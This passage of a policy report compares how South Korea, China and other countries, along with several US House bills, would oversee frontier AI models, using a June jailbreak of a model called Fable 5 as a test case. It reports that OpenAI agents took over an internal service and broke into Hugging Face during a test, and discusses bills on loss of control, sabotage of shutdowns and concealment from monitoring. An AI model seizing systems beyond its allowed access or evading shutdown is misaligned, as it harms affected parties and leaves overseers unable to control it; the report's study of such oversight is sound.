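South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of the largest models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must also send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, and large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a representative in the country. The ministry that can act on the information therefore receives it, whereas most of the risk-assessment rules that Schwab and colleagues examined elsewhere give no authority a right to see the findings.

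The safety duties apply to very few models. The Act's enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, the same as California's, and adds conditions about how advanced the model is and how serious its risks are. In January officials said they knew of no model anywhere that met all these criteria. The Act also names no catastrophic dangers, such as biological weapons or loss of control. Schwab and colleagues found that its risk categories are general, such as public health, critical infrastructure and fundamental rights.

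If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand documents and send officials to inspect a company's premises and records. If it finds a breach, it can order the company to stop or correct it. A developer that breaks its safety duties can be fined only if it also disobeys a correction order. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a fiftieth of California's maximum. A fine this small would hardly influence a frontier developer, so the ministry has to rely on the order itself and on the company's wish to keep operating in Korea.

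The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it would not impose fines and would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. The first fines therefore cannot come before late January 2027. The ministry does not appear to have issued any correction order over a frontier model's safety.

Korea's clearest use of power over an AI product came under an older law. In February 2025 the privacy regulator recommended that the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspend its chatbot app while it fixed problems with how it handled personal data. DeepSeek withdrew the app from Korean app stores for about ten weeks, but people who had already installed it could keep using it. The regulator had a specific legal standard to apply, which the ministry would lack if it wanted to restrict a model for being too good at hacking.

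The Act has no channel for reporting serious incidents. Korea's only provision for such reporting is in voluntary guidelines, which ask financial companies to tell their supervisor immediately if an AI incident that could threaten the financial system has happened or may happen. Schwab and colleagues note that this covers near misses more directly than the European code does, because a concern that an incident may occur is enough to call for a report. But the guidelines apply to banks and other financial firms that use AI, and there are no consequences for failing to report. In the summer the government was consulting on a notice for developers above the computing threshold, which might fill part of the gap.

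### China: approval before launch

China's system comes closest to licensing. Under interim rules that took effect in August 2023, a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before it opens to the public. The developer tests its own model and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which runs its own checks. The national office then adds approved services to a public list. By the end of 2024 the list contained 302 services, 238 of them added that year. A company that builds an app on a listed model goes through a simpler registration.

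Technical requirements from February 2024, which a later national standard largely carried over, show what the assessment measures. They list 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state
- discrimination
- commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
- violations of other people's rights, including privacy
- unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine

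The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000 or more of these, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

A model could pass all of this and still be able to help someone build a weapon. The 2024 requirements tell developers to pay attention to malware, biological and chemical weapons, and models that can deceive people or copy themselves, but set no tests for them. A September 2025 national framework discusses loss of control and weapons in more detail, but only as guidance. China has since added rules on labelling AI-generated content, on human-like chatbots and on agents, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops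 but does not offer to the public in China, so a dangerous internal model would not need to go through the filing process.

The CAC can demand explanations of a model's training data and algorithms, issue warnings and order corrections. If a company refuses or the case is serious, the CAC can suspend the service. It can also have foreign services blocked. The CAC uses these powers often. In the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse, which began in April 2025, it took action against more than 3,500 apps, agents and other AI products and removed about 960,000 items of content. The campaign's targets included unregistered services, tools for making fake nude images, and impersonation. There appears to be no public case of the CAC stopping a model because of a catastrophic capability.

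China has several reporting duties, none of them written for frontier models:

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | The provider finds illegal content or a user breaking the law with the service | None stated |
| Software vulnerability rules, 2021 | A company learns of a security flaw in its own network product | 2 days |
| Cyber incident rules, November 2025 | A serious incident, for example one that exposes a million people's data or costs 5 million yuan (about $700,000) | 4 hours for most companies, 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

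The first of these has no damage threshold, so in principle a developer must report a user caught hacking with its model even if the attack fails. The government has also punished companies for reporting flaws too slowly. In December 2021 the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. The company's engineers had found the Log4j flaw, one of the most serious of recent years, and told the software's maintainers without promptly telling the ministry.

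The drawback of this speed is that a company has little prospect of challenging a suspension in court. A regulator that can remove a model for helping with cyberattacks can also use the same process to remove one for discussing a banned political subject. American critics of informal licensing fear that kind of power.

### How other countries compare

Bodies that test AI models often lack the power to act on the results, as in Britain. Schwab and colleagues examined laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills from 20 "middle powers", meaning economies that matter in AI but have no frontier developer of their own. Of the 11 that have a testing body, only the European Union gives it that power.

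Eight of the 20 jurisdictions had no duty to report serious incidents involving general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Canada's model evaluation body and the Emirates' financial supervisor could have received such reports. Requiring reports to these existing institutions would be much cheaper than building a new agency.

Existing reporting duties are also often weak. Of the 27 reporting provisions the survey found across its sample, 19 state no consequence for failing to report. Outside the EU, none of the provisions in force places a binding duty on the company that built the model. No country in the sample requires anyone to report a near miss. The survey covers rules up to 30 July 2026, excludes defence and national security, and records only what the rules require, so it cannot show whether companies report anyway.

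In November, the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organization, published ratings of 24 countries, including Britain, South Korea, China and the United States. Its researchers used public documents to answer 130 factual yes-or-no questions about each country, then gave it a tier from S (the highest) to D on each of 22 indicators. Each tier has set conditions, so many minor policies cannot make up for a missing power. The report does not combine the tiers into an overall score.

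| Indicator | Minimum for tier A | Countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|---|
| Control over deployment | A filing or approval rule, or required safeguards with published tests; a way to suspend or withdraw a system; and an actual restriction since 2024 | 5 of 24 |
| Incident reporting | An official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report, and a public record of handling a specific incident since 2024 | 6 of 24 |
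| Sharing risk information across borders | A sharing agreement or joint notice, and a multinational exercise with an AI scenario | 7 of 24 |

Under these conditions, Britain could not have reached tier A for incident reporting because it has no legal duty to report. China's filing system and its removals of AI products appear to meet the conditions for tier A on deployment control. But restrictions count toward that rating whatever the reason for them. Removing a chatbot over illegal content counts as much as stopping one that could help make a pathogen, so a high rating is weak evidence that a country could handle a catastrophic capability. In addition, most of the writing team work at Chinese institutions, though a Cambridge researcher co-led the project. Outsiders can at least check a rating against the law, because the conditions are published.

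### The June jailbreak under each system

The report that led to the shutdown of Fable 5 described a narrow jailbreak that had hurt nobody. Amazon would have had no legal duty to report it in Britain or South Korea, and probably none in China.

In Britain, the report would have gone to AISI, which already knew Fable 5's safeguards and could have reproduced the jailbreak. It could also have checked whether weaker models could do the same, as Anthropic later found they could. If AISI had found this too, it could have told ministers within days that the danger was modest, helped Anthropic with the repair and asked the National Cyber Security Centre to warn defenders. Fable 5 would have stayed online throughout, which on the public evidence would have been better than a 19-day shutdown. But the model would also have stayed online if AISI had found a grave flaw and Anthropic had refused to act.

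In South Korea, the report would have arrived during the grace period. The demonstration harmed nobody, so it would not have been an obvious reason for an exceptional investigation, and the ministry would probably have asked Anthropic for an explanation. After the grace period, the ministry could demand documents and order a correction, but only if Fable 5 meets the conditions for a large model. The ministry would also have to show that Anthropic had broken one of its duties. A missed jailbreak alone would not prove this, because a developer can assess its risks properly and still miss one.

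Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so this comparison assumes a Chinese developer whose model has the same flaw. The CAC could summon the company, order a repair and suspend the service the same day. It would have a plausible legal basis, because Chinese law forbids supplying tools for breaking into networks. The developer might also have to report the flaw to the industry ministry within two days, but the 2021 rules do not make clear whether a jailbreak counts as a security flaw in a network product. The CAC could act as fast as the Commerce Department did in June, and it could cut off Chinese users without having to treat their use of the model as an export. But many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and a suspension would not affect copies already downloaded.

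## Bills in Congress that would give agencies new powers

China's internet regulator can suspend an AI service under rules written for AI, while US agencies have had to adapt laws on exports, purchasing and consumer fraud. In June and July 2026, members of the House of Representatives made four proposals that would create powers designed for frontier models. Two of them would let a cabinet secretary order a developer to shut a model down. Congress had passed none of them by early December.

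### Four proposals from one summer

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted the next day that they had not formally introduced it. The draft would have given CAISI a statutory basis and had it analyse outside auditors' reports on developers. It also covered incident reports and whistleblowers, and would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It had no section on emergency orders.

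Obernolte and Trahan never introduced the full draft. On 23 July they introduced its rules for frontier models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and added a power to suspend dangerous models. The same day, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Moran had introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 25 June.

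| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Unauthorized access to weights, loss of control, deception that raises catastrophic risk, catastrophic harm | Sabotage of a shutdown, concealment from monitoring, loss of control, unintended conduct that kills 10 people or costs $100 million | Dangerous capabilities, attempts to evade control, theft of weights, near misses |
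| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 7 days |
| Receiving agency | Commerce Department | Department of Homeland Security (DHS), through CISA | Commerce Department |
| Possible orders | Suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use | Restrict or shut down a model | Correct a failure to report |
| Maximum fines | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | $2 million a day |
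| Route to court | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of an order | No special route |
| Committee in December 2026 | House Energy and Commerce | House Homeland Security | House Energy and Commerce |

Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee that month. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) recorded that the AI Incident Reporting Act had been referred to committee, and nothing appears to have happened to the bill since.

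On 19 November Trahan outlined a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act. The new version would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). It would also keep stricter state laws, whereas the July version would have overridden the reporting duties in California and New York. Trahan had not released the new bill text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

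### What developers would have to report

The FRONTIER Act uses most of California's definition of a critical safety incident, but a developer would have to report a loss of control or a theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt. That requirement could have warned the government before the Hugging Face break-in. Between 5 and 7 July, OpenAI found that its agents had taken over an internal service. If that counted as a loss of control, the report would have been due by 10 July, a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. However, the bill does not define loss of control, so OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control of the model as a whole.

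Officials might have learned very little from such a report. The bill requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, although Commerce could ask for more by regulation. The reports would go to a new under secretary for AI security, whose only funding under the bill would be registration fees. An August essay, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticizes this weakness. Trahan's rewrite would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department.

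The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill may fit the incident poorly because its text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, although Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after the disclosure. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, responded to the incident by seeking to add language on containing models to that bill, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

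The Kill Switch Act would also leave a gap by covering a company only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this would exempt a new model until at least the following January, even though a model's flaws are least understood when it is new. DHS would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and could close the gap then.

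The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the most useful information. A developer would have seven days to report that its model could help people without expertise make a biological weapon, even if nobody had tried to use it that way. It would also have to report near misses, meaning serious incidents that only luck or someone else's actions prevented. The Commerce Department would choose which models to cover, and would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

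Moran's bill also tries to make reporting safer for developers by barring any government from using a report to regulate the developer that filed it or to bring an enforcement action against it. But an exception lets agencies use the information to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. An export letter like the one in June would probably fit that exception, so a developer could still fear that a candid report would lead to its model being taken off the market.

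### How the Kill Switch Act's shutdown order works

The AI Kill Switch Act would first make companies keep the technical ability to stop a model running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. After an incident, DHS could order a company to use that ability:

1. DHS, acting through CISA's director, consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
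2. It orders action in proportion to the incident, from suspending some accounts to a complete shutdown.
3. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and operating data, notifies users where practicable and confirms to DHS that it has complied.
4. DHS checks this through an audit, an inspection or technical data, and sends Congress a report on the incident and the order.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order stays in force. DHS has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal.
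6. The company can ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order within 60 days of receiving it.

A company that defied an order for 19 days, the length of time Fable 5 was unavailable, could owe up to $380 million. Other violations, such as failing to report an incident, carry fines of up to $2 million a day. DHS must offer a hearing before imposing either fine.

DHS could use this power only after a covered incident had occurred, not in response to a warning alone. The order would have no expiry date, and the bill does not require DHS to give the company written reasons.

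A built-in shutdown function may be a security risk. A hacker or disgruntled employee who gained control of it could switch off a model that hospitals or banks depended on. An attacker could also forge a government order. The bill limits this danger by leaving the controls with the company rather than giving DHS a remote switch. Companies that run models on their own servers already have most of the ability the bill requires, as Anthropic showed when it took two models offline within five hours. The added risk would therefore depend mainly on how DHS wrote the rules. A requirement for one fast, central switch would create a more attractive target than separate controls that need several people's approval. The bill directs DHS to consider the effect on critical infrastructure, and lists a move to a backup system or an earlier model among the possible measures.

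Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the requirement, compares shutdown controls to a car's brakes in a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. He argues that developers with good controls will release products faster and win more customers. But a company cannot switch off copies of a model once it has published the weights.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could act before anyone was harmed, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, with the same thresholds of 50 victims or $1 billion of damage, but its definition also covers help with cyber weapons. An order could restrict only certain users or purposes, and it could apply to models that never leave the company.

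The secretary would usually start with a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too urgent to give notice and wait for a fix, the secretary would have to explain why in writing. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the secretary would have to share all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and it could continue only if the secretary made a new finding. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

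These rules would give a developer far more information than Anthropic received in June, but until the secretary issues a final order, a court could hear only a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A company could therefore lose the use of a model for 45 days before a judge considered the evidence. Under these rules, the 19-day shutdown of Fable 5 would have ended before that happened.

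The requirement for technical evidence is also weak. The secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the department has already published methods for making one, so the secretary can avoid the assessment by not publishing any. The secretary must consult the new under secretary but can overrule that official. The emergency section gives CAISI no role.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause is apparently meant to prevent improvised orders, but officials could avoid it by giving a different reason. In his June letter, for example, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use Anthropic's models, a risk that need not be imminent or catastrophic.

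### Designs from outside Congress

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would rely mainly on routine supervision. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks in five areas: hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and weapons such as biological and nuclear arms. Government examiners would test models and inspect companies' safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Developers would also tell the government every quarter how far they had automated their own research. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

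The FRONTIER Act would rely more on private organizations to examine developers. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would report to Commerce at least every six months and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary. Developers would not have to hire a verifier until Commerce had licensed one with room for new clients. ARI argues that no healthy market for verifiers exists today, so the government should do the examinations itself at first and always keep some of them.

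ARI's emergency order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to extend it. The government would therefore have to defend its order in court within days, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the developer has to wait for a final order and then sue.

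The Atlantic Council's more modest plan would restrict the use of existing export powers. BIS would need a written finding from CAISI to issue an order, Congress would receive notice within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days. Rasser proposes a new security review agency. It could make testers more independent of the commerce secretary, who oversees both CAISI and BIS, but it would have to compete with CAISI for scarce specialists.

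The agency that tests a model also needs some power over its launch. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that mandatory testing constrains a developer very little if the agency cannot block a release and the developer may go ahead once a deadline passes. Suppose an agency has 30 days to test a model and finds on day 25 that the model can help an amateur make a pathogen. If the agency can only warn the developer, the developer may still launch on day 31.

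A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have made developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, with daily fines for refusing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. It would not have required the models to pass. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would go further, according to Broadband Breakfast. AI companies would need a federal charter and would have to renew it every ten years. They could release a high-risk system only after tests at an isolated government site, and inspectors could shut systems down in an emergency.

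### What each proposal would have done in June

The Amazon jailbreak of Fable 5 was narrow and had hurt nobody, so it is hard to say whether laws written for catastrophes would cover it.

| Proposal | Would Anthropic have had to report the jailbreak? | Could officials have taken Fable 5 offline? |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably not | Only if they found an imminent catastrophic risk |
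| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | No, without a covered incident |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Possibly, as a near miss | Not under this bill |
| ARI's blueprint | Only if it counted as a safety incident | Yes, but for more than 72 hours only by going to court |

The draft Great American AI Act treated any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as a critical safety incident. That definition would have covered jailbreaks, including many trivial ones, and the FRONTIER Act dropped the category. The draft allowed 15 days for a report, so Anthropic's report could have arrived long after the shutdown.

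The AI Incident Reporting Act would probably have required Anthropic to report the hacking ability of the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before anyone found a jailbreak. The jailbreak might also have counted as a near miss, since the people who found it happened to mean no harm. Anthropic could have argued that the jailbreak posed no serious risk because weaker models could reproduce the demonstration. None of the bills would have required Amazon to report what it found in another company's model.

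If the FRONTIER Act had been law, Lutnick could have tried a provisional order. He would have had to state the basis for the order, any repair that would remove the danger, and the conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic's evidence about other models would have been useful at a hearing, because the bill's definition covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available". But the decision after the hearing could have come as late as 40 days after the order, so Anthropic might still have preferred to negotiate.

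Under ARI's design, the government would have had to justify its order much sooner. Lutnick sent his letter on the evening of Friday 12 June, so the order would have lapsed on Monday evening unless the government had gone to court. Based on the public evidence, a judge would probably have refused to extend the order, though classified evidence might have changed that.

The Atlantic Council's 30-day limit would not have shortened the 19-day shutdown. Its requirement for a written finding might have prevented the order, because Anthropic says CAISI considered Fable 5's safeguards extremely strong. If CAISI had instead found a serious gap, Anthropic would have learned from the finding what to repair.

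### Should the government be able to block a model?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports giving the government power to block dangerous models if that power comes with safeguards. His position is consistent with his company's experience in June, when the government shut down Fable 5 without clear criteria or an easy way to appeal, both of which a statute could provide.

The Trump administration opposes licensing. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast. The FRONTIER Act partly fits that position because developers would not need approval to launch a model, though large developers would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model. The administration may still dislike the clause that makes the emergency procedure exclusive, since it would limit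 officials' ability to act by private letter.

The most serious objection to a blocking power is that an administration could use it against political opponents. The FRONTIER Act gives the decision to the commerce secretary, a political appointee, and a provisional order could ruin a launch before a court considered the evidence. The high threshold offers some protection, because a secretary would struggle to argue that a model's political answers might kill 50 people. But a false claim about the model's hacking ability would be much easier to make and harder for outsiders to check.

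Early court review is the best protection against that kind of abuse, and ARI's version causes little delay because the order takes effect before the court rules. The government would have three days to prepare its evidence, some of it perhaps classified. That is demanding, but an official who has just shut down a product used by millions of people should already have most of the evidence.

An administration could also protect a friendly company by doing nothing. Under both shutdown bills, the secretary "may" issue an order but does not have to, even after the most alarming report. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to refer imminent dangers to the secretary, but the secretary could ignore a referral without giving reasons. Requiring the secretary to answer each referral in writing, at least to the congressional committees, would make referrals harder to ignore.

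### Prospects in the new Congress

Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu told Bloomberg Government in November that the Kill Switch Act could pass before then. If it does not, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

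Those majorities are too small to override a veto. If every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. The FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors when it was introduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will press for frontier safety laws but calls their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

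Democrats also have less reason to accept the compromises they made in the summer. Rebecca Kern, a technology policy reporter, told Broadband Breakfast that Democrats could push for stronger safeguards next year. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting another bill on testing, audits and disclosure. He has said he would reject any federal law that stops states from setting stricter rules.
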